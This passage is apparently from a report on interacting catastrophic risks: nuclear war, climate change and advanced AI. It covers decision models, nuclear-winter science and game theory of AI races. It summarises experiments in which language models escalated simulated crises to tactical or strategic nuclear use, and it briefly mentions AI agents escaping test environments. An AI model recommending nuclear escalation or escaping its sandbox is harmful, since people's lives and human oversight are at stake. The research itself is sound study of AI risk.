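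The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. In the earlier example, the council that waits behind a low sea wall is acting as if the chance of an early flood is below 12 per cent. A government that sets the alert level of its nuclear weapons has implicitly weighed the danger of an attack against the danger of a mistaken launch. If it writes down the probabilities it is assuming, others can challenge them.

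This reply shows that a planner must act on some view of the odds, but not that the view is any good or that a calculation will improve it. In the invented world with a damaged climate and advanced AI, the nuclear hazard is three times its basic rate and the AI hazard is 6 per cent, so the nuclear action is better if the basic rate is above 2 per cent a decade. Suppose the planner uses the Jeffreys estimate and treats every nuclear war as the end of the world. The expected rate is then 5.7 per cent, which makes the nuclear action look far better, but the probability that the true rate is above 2 per cent is only 57 per cent. The average is high because of a small chance of very high rates, and that chance depends partly on the prior. Defenders of the calculation would say that a planner ought to care about those rates. A critic can fairly answer that the wide margin hides how little the planner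 knows. A planner can also choose without settling on one set of probabilities.

Carpenter and colleagues also want numerical estimates. They propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism by estimating their losses from an imagined radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Repeating the process would identify dangers that people had not yet imagined, and might also show that some frightening scenarios are implausible when examined in detail. It would still miss some dangers, so any total it produced would be incomplete.

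### How much an action helps

The evidence is weakest on how well measures against these catastrophes work. Willis and colleagues list measures for each of the six hazards, including smaller nuclear arsenals and a pause in AI development until safety rules exist. Their summary table doesn't estimate how much any measure would reduce the risk or what it would cost. It lists no measure for recovery from an AI catastrophe because the possible outcomes are too uncertain. The models in earlier sections use assumptions instead, such as Barrett's range of 10 to 90 per cent for how much food storage or asteroid tracking would help.

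Researchers can measure how some interventions affect a single step towards a catastrophe. An air force could count false alarms before and after it replaced a warning system, and a laboratory could test how often a new safeguard stops an AI agent from leaving its test environment. But the planner needs the effect on the whole hazard. In the nuclear model with two branches, halving the number of false alarms affects only wars that begin with a mistaken belief about an attack. If such wars make up a third of the total and all of them start with a false alarm, the nuclear hazard falls by a sixth. The one-third share is an assumption, because nobody has measured it.

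## Evidence on how each risk changes the others

To estimate how much AI multiplies the nuclear hazard, a planner needs the chance of nuclear war in a decade with advanced AI and the chance in an otherwise identical decade without it. No historical record contains both. Researchers have studied parts of the links between risks, such as how smoke spreads, whether droughts contribute to civil wars, and what language models recommend in imagined crises, but a decision model requires the total effect of one risk on another.

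### From nuclear war to the climate

Nuclear explosions over cities would start very large fires. If soot from these fires rose into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes it out, it could stay there for years, block sunlight and cool the ground. Scientists in the early 1980s called the result nuclear winter. Since 2007, researchers have also simulated smaller wars.

In these simulations, between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot usually enter the stratosphere. At the low end, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and calories from the world's main crops fall by about 7 per cent for several years. At the high end, a war with 4,400 warheads cuts those calories by around 90 per cent, and more than five billion people could starve.

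The U.S. Congress ordered the National Academies' review of this science, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It proposed four scenarios for future simulations, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and assumed that each country would use half its stockpile. Its largest war is therefore less than half the size of the one used to estimate five billion deaths.

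Studies largely agree that cooling would be severe if a lot of soot reached the upper atmosphere, and the main dispute is whether it would get there, according to Ross (2025) in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. The National Academies list reasons for doubt: past city fires may be a poor guide because building materials have changed, a blast can put out flames as well as start them, and nobody knows how much soot rain would remove on the way up. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 did reach the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and lifted it further. But those fires put up at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest of the simulated wars.

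Estimates of how long the soot would stay in the atmosphere also differ between models. For an injection of 5 million tonnes, the time for the soot to decline to 37 per cent of the initial amount ranges from two or three years in one model to about eight in another, according to the National Academies. After a decade, 2 per cent of the soot would remain if that time were two and a half years, and 29 per cent if it were eight.

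The effect of soot on sunlight is better understood. For injections of up to about 5 million tonnes of soot, each million tonnes still aloft in the second year reduces the sunlight reaching the ground by about 2.7 watts per square metre, or roughly 1.5 per cent. Larger amounts have less effect per tonne, because soot cannot block light that other soot has already blocked. Halving the number of warheads in a very large war might therefore reduce the loss of sunlight by much less than half.

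Each step from the choice of targets to the price of food adds uncertainty. Suppose there are six steps, and each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the final figure is uncertain by a factor of about five. If they are all in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 64. The National Academies conclude that these accumulated uncertainties prevent precise estimates of the consequences of any given war.

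According to Ross, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally doubted it. He attributes much of this disagreement to institutional interests, since severe cooling would make a first strike dangerous for the country that launched it. Those interests may explain why the two groups seldom work together, but they are not evidence about how high the soot would rise. If leaders believed that an attack would starve their own people, they might be less likely to launch one, so the expected severity of a war could also change its probability.

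The invented world with four live states cannot include any of this, because nuclear war ends everything there. A version with survivors would need a third kind of climate, because sudden cooling is not the reverse of gradual warming. The National Academies warn against predicting the effects of such cooling by inverting studies of warming. The modeller could estimate how long the cold climate lasts from how long the soot stays in the atmosphere. However, changes to oceans and ice could persist for decades after the soot clears, and some research suggests that very large soot injections could bring an ice age lasting centuries.

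### From climate change to nuclear war

Climate change could contribute to war by destroying harvests, driving people from their homes or intensifying disputes over water. The best evidence concerns wars within countries. In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) used structured elicitation to find out what a divided field could agree on. They interviewed 11 experts at length, then brought them together to discuss the results. Some of the participants wrote on the website New Security Beat that the group included researchers who had disagreed most loudly in public.

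The experts agreed that climate has affected armed conflict within countries, but judged that poverty and weak government have been substantially more influential. They considered the mechanisms linking climate to conflict a key uncertainty. Hendrix (2019), a member of the panel, describes the past effect as relatively modest and reports that the experts expected climate's role as a risk factor to grow fivefold with 4°C of warming.

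If climate now adds 5 per cent to the number of civil conflicts, a contribution five times as large would add 25 per cent. The total would then rise by only 19 per cent, from 105 to 125 conflicts for every 100 that would occur without climate's contribution.

The planner then has to get from civil conflict to nuclear war. If a share *s* of the nuclear hazard comes from civil conflicts, and warming multiplies those conflicts by *k*, the whole nuclear hazard is multiplied by

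1 + s × (k − 1).

If *k* is 1.19 and the invented share is one-fifth, the multiplier is 1.04. The invented world uses 1.5, which would require civil conflict to become three and a half times as common. The difference changes the best first action in that world, where the planner should start with climate protection if the multiplier is above about 1.1 and with the nuclear hazard if it is below.

This calculation covers only one path. Warming could also worsen relations between nuclear-armed states directly, for example through a dispute over a shared river, and the elicitation did not cover wars between states. The multiplier could therefore be larger than 1.04, but studies of civil war cannot show how much larger.

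In *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, Hulme objects that the elicitation blurs the difference between climate and climate change. A region may have more conflict because its climate has always been dry, or because a drought struck one year. Neither case shows how a change in the long-run climate would affect conflict, which a planner needs to know when deciding how much to cut emissions.

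### From AI to nuclear war

AI could affect both branches of Baum and colleagues' nuclear model, first strikes and responses to a mistaken belief about an attack.

AI in warning systems could reduce false alarms or add new ones. Software that combines radar and satellite data might reject errors that would fool a tired officer, or make new errors that nobody understands in time. If it halved the number of false alarms but made leaders 50 per cent more likely to act on each one, the danger from false alarms would fall by a quarter. If it halved the number but made leaders three times as likely to act, the danger would rise by half.

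AI could also threaten second-strike forces, the submarines and mobile missiles that let a country retaliate after an attack. These forces survive because they are hard to find. A state that feared that an enemy could use AI to track its forces might launch early in a crisis rather than risk losing them. Even a false belief in such a capability could have this effect.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites Johnson's argument that faster decisions and opaque machine reasoning could also undermine the careful signalling that keeps deterrence stable. Payne also cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which suggest that a nuclear threat backed by an automated system may be more credible because people have less control over it. A more credible threat might prevent an attack, but the same loss of control would make a mistake harder to stop.

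These arguments do not settle whether AI raises or lowers the nuclear hazard overall. In the invented world with a stable climate and advanced AI, the planner should work on the nuclear hazard if AI multiplies it by more than 1.5, and on the AI hazard otherwise.

### Language models in simulated crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Leaders may still rely on analysis from language models, so researchers have tested what these models choose in simulated crises.

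In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models act as eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all the models in that study were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, in some cases to nuclear use.

Payne ran longer contests in which three newer models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with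 a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the affected side knew about it.

The table gives the share of plays in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

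Each percentage is based on only 14 plays, so 7 per cent is a single play. Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of plays without a deadline and in every play with one. This fits the concern about short decision times, but Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

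*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use with a different design. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that increased the pressure. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, with the answer choices in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

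Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its escalation responses and chose threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy between states. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

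The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. Language may also affect the answers. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) also investigates this finding.

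Both experiments included GPT-5.2, so the choice of model alone cannot explain why nuclear use was so much more common in Payne's. Part of the gap arises because Payne counted whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each of 16 independent turns would give a 28 per cent chance over a game, which is still far below Payne's figures. The rest of the gap may come from the design of his games, in which two rivals respond to each other's escalation and one of them wins.

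Neither experiment can supply the multiplier. The models in Payne's games acted as leaders, whereas a real government would be more likely to use them as advisers. Jensen and colleagues had the models choose from fixed answers and had no human responses for comparison, so their results do not show whether the models are more or less cautious than the officials they might advise. The researchers call for work that collects experts' answers to the same scenarios and studies people and models working together. An experiment could assign some groups of officials to manage a simulated crisis with AI advice and others without it. This would measure the effect of advice once a crisis has begun, but the planner would still need to know how AI changes the number of crises.

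### Between AI and the climate

AI affects the climate most directly through electricity use. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 485 in 2025, a rise of 17 per cent, although AI accounts for only part of this. If each kilowatt-hour produced 0.45 kg of CO2, data centres' electricity use in 2025 would have produced about 0.2 billion tonnes, compared with world emissions of roughly 40 billion.

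As the National Academies note, warming is nearly proportional to the total CO2 that people have emitted, at about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes. A decade of data-centre electricity use at the 2025 level would therefore warm the planet by about a thousandth of a degree, and ten times as much electricity would warm it by about a hundredth of a degree. That electricity use matters for grids and national targets, but it would hardly change the chance of a climate catastrophe.

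The indirect effects could be larger and could go either way. AI might help run electricity grids with more wind and solar power, or help design better batteries. If it reduced world emissions by 1 per cent, it would save almost twice as much CO2 as all data centres emit. But AI could also make oil cheaper to find or speed up economic growth, and a 1 per cent rise would add the same amount. Modellers can estimate the emissions from AI's electricity use fairly well, but these are probably the smallest part of its effect on the climate.

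The network for the invented world has no arrow from AI to the next decade's climate. To add one, the modeller would need an estimate of AI's total effect on emissions, not just the effect of its electricity use.

Climate change would probably slow AI development, because heatwaves and water shortages can interrupt data centres and a poorer world would have less money to build them. But a government dealing with repeated disasters might spend less time supervising AI developers, which could make the technology more dangerous.

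### How war could change AI

A war that humanity survived could delay AI by destroying chip factories, power stations and laboratories. It could also speed up military AI, much as the Second World War sped up the development of nuclear weapons. Governments in a hurry might drop safety tests, and international agreements on AI might collapse. These are possible mechanisms, and one historical comparison is not enough to estimate the size of their effects.

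The invented figures show why delaying advanced AI would not necessarily make it safer. Suppose a war permanently cuts the chance that AI becomes advanced from 50 to 25 per cent a decade but weakens oversight, so that the hazard of advanced AI rises from 6 to 9 per cent a decade. Ignoring other dangers, the chance of an AI catastrophe within twenty years falls from 3 to about 2 per cent. Over a century, however, it rises from 39 to 42 per cent, because AI probably becomes advanced anyway and the higher hazard then applies in every later decade.

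In a model that recorded only the delay, the war would appear to improve AI safety. To avoid this, the model would have to include the quality of oversight in its state, as well as the level of AI.

### Great-power tension as a common cause

Even a long and accurate record of two risks might not show how one affects the other, because something else could cause both. For example, tension between great powers makes nuclear war more likely and gives governments a reason to develop military AI quickly.

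Suppose that half of all decades are tense and half are calm, and that AI has no effect on the chance of war.

| | Tense decade | Calm decade |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid military AI development | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of nuclear war | 7% | 1% |

If 80 per cent of decades with rapid AI development are tense, and the chance of nuclear war is 7 per cent in a tense decade and 1 per cent in a calm one, then the chance of war averages 5.8 per cent in decades with rapid development. In decades with slow development it is 2.2 per cent. A ban on military AI would leave the overall average at 4 per cent, because the tension would remain. An analyst who treated the difference as an effect of AI would wrongly conclude that rapid development multiplies the chance of war by 2.6.

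A planner needs the probability of war if someone slows AI development, which statisticians distinguish from the probability of war given that AI development is observed to be slow. In a decision network, tension would have one arrow to AI development and another to war. When the planner sets the pace of AI development, the arrow from tension to AI development no longer operates. The planner's choice can then affect war only through an arrow from AI development to war, which this example does not have.

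If the analyst can measure tension, comparing tense decades only with other tense decades removes the error. In the table, war is equally likely in tense decades whether AI development is rapid or slow. But if AI development raises tension, and tension leads to war, holding tension constant hides a real effect of AI. The analyst needs to know whether the tension or the AI development came first, so a dynamic network should record tension before and after each change in AI.

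The same problem affects the evidence on climate and conflict, since poverty can make a country more vulnerable to both drought and civil war. It also limits what Szymanski and colleagues' network of fifty risks can show, because two risks that are often active in the same month may share a cause, and removing one would then not affect the other. Experiments such as Jensen and colleagues' avoid this problem because the researchers change the country or the wording, but they can do so only in imaginary crises.

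### Vulnerability as part of the state

A more basic objection is that a list of links between three hazards leaves out the system they strike. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that features of the global system as a whole contribute to the risk of catastrophe. CSER's *global systemic risk*, a project page from a Cambridge research centre, describes how local shocks can spread through connected societies and how slow stresses can wear down their resilience. On a strong version of this view, most of the danger comes from the structure of trade, finance and government, so a model should start with that structure rather than with separate hazards.

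Research on nuclear winter offers some support. In simulations of a war between India and Pakistan that produces 27 million tonnes of soot, about 1.4 billion people have no food after two years if international trade stops. If the world instead shares its food evenly and households waste none, there is enough for everyone to survive. The soot is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how people distribute and use food.

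A decision model can include the world's vulnerability as part of its state. Suppose that war, climate change and AI each have a 10 per cent chance per decade of causing a severe shock, and that in a vulnerable world 40 per cent of such shocks become global catastrophes. Adding the three risks gives about a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe per decade. Halving the chance of one kind of shock reduces this to about 10 per cent. Halving the chance that any shock becomes a catastrophe, for example by storing food and protecting trade, reduces it to about 6 per cent. A model that includes vulnerability can therefore be used to evaluate measures that protect the whole system, which a model of only the three hazards would leave out.

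This answers much of the objection, but not all. A modeller can add food stocks because people already know they matter, but some weaknesses may become visible only during a crisis. People also change the system when they respond to a shock. For example, a government that bans food exports protects its own citizens but worsens the shortage elsewhere. Fragility therefore depends partly on choices that a fixed transition table does not represent.

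The table summarises the evidence for each link. A model would need estimates of how much one risk changes the probability or severity of the next, but most of the available numbers measure something else.

| Link | Likely effect | Main kind of evidence | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war to climate | Sudden cooling | Physical simulations | Soot lifetime and lost sunlight, but the amount of soot is disputed |
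| Climate to nuclear war | Probably more likely | Expert elicitation on civil conflict | Climate's role in civil conflict, but not in nuclear war |
| AI to nuclear war | Unclear | Arguments about mechanisms, simulated crises | How often language models choose nuclear options, but not the effect on war |
| AI to climate | Unclear | Electricity use, arguments about other effects | Electricity use, but not the total effect |
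| Climate to AI | Probably slower development, perhaps weaker oversight | Arguments about mechanisms | No established figure |
| Nuclear war to AI | Delay or faster military development, weaker oversight | Arguments about mechanisms, one historical comparison | No established figure |
| Great-power tension to nuclear war and AI | War more likely, AI development faster | Arguments about mechanisms | No established figure |
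| Fragile global systems to all three | More damage from each shock | Food simulations, systems theory | Hunger with and without food sharing, but no general figure |

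## Several governments instead of one planner

In the invented world with four live states, limited AI becomes advanced with probability 0.5 a decade, whatever the planner does. A Markov decision process can treat that probability as fixed if the change is a natural process, but if it depends on another government's decision, the probability may change as soon as the planner adopts a new policy. Suppose a rival raised its nuclear alert level in a tenth of past crises, during years when the planner's government seldom raised its own. If the government puts that figure in its transition table and then decides to raise its alert level in every crisis, the rival will probably respond, and the table does not account for that response.

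### Games with states

A stochastic game extends the MDP to several decision makers. Each player chooses an action, the transition probabilities depend on the combination of actions, and each player has its own rewards. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) uses such games to model attackers and defenders of computer systems. A Markov strategy is one player's policy, except that it may assign probabilities to several actions instead of naming one. The players' strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium if no player could do better from any state by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.

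A game can have several equilibria with different values, whereas a discounted MDP has only one set of optimal values. This is because each player's best action depends on what it expects the others to do. Two governments may both disarm if each expects the other to disarm, or both keep their weapons if each expects the other to keep them. An analyst who has solved the game may therefore still not know which equilibrium will occur.

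### Two countries and one nuclear hazard

When the climate is damaged and AI is advanced, the future is worth 2.5 to the world if it survives the decade, and the nuclear action removes six percentage points of hazard. One decade of action is therefore worth 0.75 × 0.06 × 2.5 = 0.1125 to the world. If two equal countries each receive half of the future's value, the action is worth about 0.056 to each. If it costs between 0.056 and 0.1125, for example 0.08, the countries would benefit from taking it jointly, but neither would bear the full cost alone.

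This calculation holds the value of the future fixed, although that value depends on what the countries do later. If they must choose between paying in every decade and never paying, the two limits fall to about 0.050 and 0.099, and a cost of 0.08 is still between them.

Dividing the work does not solve the problem. Suppose each country can remove three of the six points for 0.04. That reduction is worth only 0.028 to the country that makes it, so each does better not to contribute, whatever the other does. In the only Markov perfect equilibrium, neither contributes and the hazard stays at 18 per cent.

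The result changes if the measure works only when both countries take part, as with a treaty to take missiles off alert. A country that expects the other to join would give up 0.04 and gain 0.056 by joining, so it joins too. If it expects the other to stay out, it would give up 0.04 and gain nothing, so it also stays out. Both countries joining and both staying out are therefore equilibria.

Countries can also cooperate by responding to what the other did in the past. In the version with divided work, each could promise to contribute until the other stops, and then to stop for good. Keeping the promise is worth 1.132 to each country over the long run and cheating is worth 1.129, so each has a slight incentive to keep it. This is not a Markov strategy, because it responds to past cheating even though the cheating leaves the state of the climate and AI unchanged. Carrying out the threat also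 hurts the country that does it, because it faces the higher hazard too.

### Generations that cannot bargain

Governments in power at the same time can negotiate with each other. Pitsuwan (2022), in *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*, studies players who cannot, because they decide one generation after another. Each generation lives for two periods and decides, while young, whether to use a new technology that benefits only itself. The technology is either safe or dangerous, and nobody knows which. If it is dangerous, each use may cause a temporary catastrophe that harms both young and old. A catastrophe reveals the danger, and nobody uses the technology again. Each use without a catastrophe makes the next generation more confident that the technology is safe.

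The state in this game is the probability that the technology is dangerous. In every equilibrium where all generations follow the same Markov strategy, they use the technology if that probability is below some cut-off. Pitsuwan finds a range of possible cut-offs, because each generation has two opposing motives. It has a reason to hold back, because using the technology safely encourages the next generation to use it, when the present one will be old and exposed. But if the next generation will use the technology anyway, the present one may as well take the benefit first.

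A planner would also count the harm to the old, which the young ignore, and the value of the information to all later generations. The table applies Pitsuwan's formulas to an invented case in which the benefit is a fifth of the damage and a dangerous technology causes a catastrophe in half of the periods when someone uses it.

| Weight on the next period | Planner's cut-off | Equilibrium cut-offs | Use in equilibrium |
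|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 32–53% | Too much |
| 0.75 | 38% | 29–64% | Can match the planner's |
| 0.98 | 86% | 27–78% | Too little |

The ignored harm to the old matters most when the weight is low, and the ignored information matters most when it is high. Here an equilibrium matches the planner's choice if the weight is between about 0.61 and 0.96. Pitsuwan proves that some such range always exists, but nothing in the game leads the generations to the planner's cut-off. If everyone knows which generation will be the last, the only equilibrium cut-off is 40 per cent, which a generation would choose if it considered only its first period.

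The patient planner's high cut-off of 86 per cent makes sense when the damage is temporary, because it soon becomes clear if a technology is dangerous, while a safe one benefits every later generation. If the damage is permanent, that cut-off falls to 9 per cent. The equilibrium cut-offs fall only to between 16 and 27 per cent, because each generation counts only the damage during its own lifetime. Every equilibrium in this example therefore involves too much risk when the catastrophe is irreversible.

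### Whether to race for AGI

Recent game models in this field mostly concern competition over AGI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for racing before arguing against it. Proponents of racing argue that AGI may be feasible soon, and that the first state to control it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other state. The security of the other states would then depend on who won. If a rival is going to race anyway, a state that holds back avoids little of the danger from AI and adds the danger of being dominated. Racing might also help with safety, because researchers may need powerful systems to learn how to align them.

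*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe, so in this model no level of danger gives either state a reason to slow down.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against even the likely winner's interests. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems. Even if alignment were solved, the risks of misuse, preventive war and a gradual loss of human control would remain, and the laws and treaties that might reduce them take time. Winning may also bring less than it seems to, since a narrow lead might not bring domination and rivals could steal the leading model.

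They also claim that a race would make nuclear war more likely. AI could weaken deterrence by exposing second-strike forces and shortening decision times. A race would add tension and leave less time to negotiate, and a state that expected to lose might attack first. They concede that AI could make some military decisions more reliable, and they do not estimate the size of any of these effects.

They start from the payoffs in the case for racing and change them in three steps. Each number is the payoff to one state.

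| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Races alone | Holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Higher risks from a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Smaller prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. In the bottom row, each state does best by copying the other. The change from the third row to the bottom row matters most, because in the third row a state still never does worse by racing than by showing restraint. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even in the bottom row, so the argument shows that cooperation is possible but not that states will achieve it.

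Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a state can influence whether its rival races, so treating the probability that the rival races as fixed is misleading. The top row illustrates this if its numbers are treated as real quantities, although only their order matters in the original. If the rival races half the time whatever the state does, racing is worth 3 on average and holding back 1.5. If the rival instead races 90 per cent of the time when the state races and 20 per cent of the time when it holds back, racing is worth 2.2 and holding back 2.4. Holding back is then better even with the payoffs from the case for racing, provided that the rival can see that the state is holding back and respond.

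### When the size of the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a shared danger, however large, would not stop two states from racing to deploy AGI. In the model, either state can deploy first at a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and the first state gains V. Otherwise both states lose D. A state that waits lets its rival deploy and faces the same chance of losing D, so D does not affect its decision. If the winner takes everything, each state deploys when V exceeds I/π.

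With invented values of π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 1,000, a state deploys if V is above 12.5, but it expects a net gain only if V is above 262.5. Doubling D raises the second threshold to 512.5 but doesn't change the first. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A state that believes it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.85 and the rival's with probability 0.8, it would deploy an AGI worth nothing to forestall the rival.

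The result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike first can expect peace to continue, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In intermediate cases, one state's waiting has some chance of making the other wait too. If that chance is 10 per cent and both states get 0 when they wait, the deployment threshold in the example rises from 12.5 to 37.5. At 50 per cent, it rises to 137.5. D affects the decision again in these cases, because waiting might prevent the catastrophe.

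*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two states choose whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and the harm from losing control of it. If that harm is great enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it is smaller, they may pause only if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the other races. If it is smaller still, both race, especially when they are nearly level in capability.

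A simplified version shows how this fits with Tan's result. Suppose that the states are equal, winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and a state that races alone always wins. If the loss from a catastrophe is greater than about 2.3, a state does best to pause when its rival pauses. When its rival races, it does best to race too, however large the loss, because pausing would leave the 15 per cent risk in place. In Roussel and colleagues' full model, a leading state that pauses may still win, so pausing can reduce the danger.

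The outcome also depends on who bears the loss. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models a game in which the unsafe developer loses its winnings in a disaster, but the safe developer's payoff is not reduced. If players must always be safe or always unsafe, both choices are equilibria when the maximum risk is between about 52 and 92 per cent. Above that range, safety is the only equilibrium. Tan proposes either restoring such private costs through liability or sharing the prize. In Tan's model, an equal split removes the reason to deploy first.

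### Pacing under the threat of a race

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for companies to pace the frontier, which means slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, while safety improves at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face the risk of a catastrophe that would permanently end their profits.

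Of constant racing and lasting joint pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, only pacing is when it is high, and both are in between. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle range, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing 0.345, but a firm whose rival always races still does best to race. Faster safety progress and greater patience both favour pacing. So does a higher hazard, unlike in Tan's model, because a leader that slows down reduces the danger.

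The firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one speeds up. Secrecy weakens this threat. With the same payoffs and a constant hazard, a firm gets 0.40 from pacing, while a firm that cheats gets 0.345 if its rival notices at once and up to 0.417 if the rival takes long enough to find out. The agreement therefore fails if firms can hide their progress for too long. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but their players care only about profits and face no separate risk of war.

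### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a different threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project through cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. The paper does not present this argument as a formal model, and none of the formal models described here includes sabotage as an action.

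*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what such a deterrence system would need: clear limits that rivals can monitor, and projects secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for other states to watch and disrupt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better chips and algorithms would eventually make large data centres unnecessary, so deterrence might only delay AI. If cyber defences improved, missiles might be the only way left to threaten a rival's project.

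A joint model would have to count both effects. In the invented world with a damaged climate and advanced AI, a threat of sabotage that halved the AI hazard would lower it by three percentage points, so the threat would make the world safer only if it added less than three points to the nuclear hazard. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

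The leading state could also try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might credibly promise not to use a decisive advantage against them, and so reduce the risk of preventive war. Such a promise is hardest to make credible when rivals are confident that the United States would both gain the advantage and use it, and may work better when they are unsure.

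### Uses for the planner's solution

The planner's solution is still a useful benchmark. In the two-country example, paying 0.08 in every decade gives the world a value of 2.265, compared with 2.208 if nobody ever acts. The difference of 0.057 is the most that an agreement on this measure could add, so negotiating and verifying the agreement should cost no more than that.

A single government can also use an MDP if it states how it expects the others to behave. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in their game, when a player's rival follows a Markov strategy, at least one of the player's best replies is also a Markov strategy. The government can therefore build the rival's rule into its transition table and solve the problem as an ordinary MDP. The resulting policy depends on that rule. In the example with payoffs of 0.40 and 0.345, a firm should race against a rival that always races, but pace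 with one that is willing to pace. The government should also check whether the rival would still want to follow the assumed rule after seeing the policy.

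## How results change with the modelling choices

In the invented world with four live states, the best first action is to protect the climate, but its value is only slightly higher than that of the nuclear action (3.128 against 3.117). Different assumptions may therefore change which action is best. The table shows the results if the planner stops discounting (β = 1), and if β stays at 0.75 but a damaged climate no longer raises the nuclear hazard.

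| Version of the model | Climate action | Nuclear action | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.128 | 3.117 | Climate |
| No discounting | 9.049 | 9.078 | Nuclear |
| No effect of climate on war | 3.161 | 3.164 | Nuclear |

The climate action lowers the chance of climate damage by 20 percentage points, and the nuclear action lowers the chance of catastrophe by two. The climate action is therefore better only if a stable climate, instead of a damaged one, is worth more than about 10.4 per cent of survival. It is worth 12.5 per cent in the original model, 9.4 per cent without discounting, and 9.9 per cent without the effect of climate on war.

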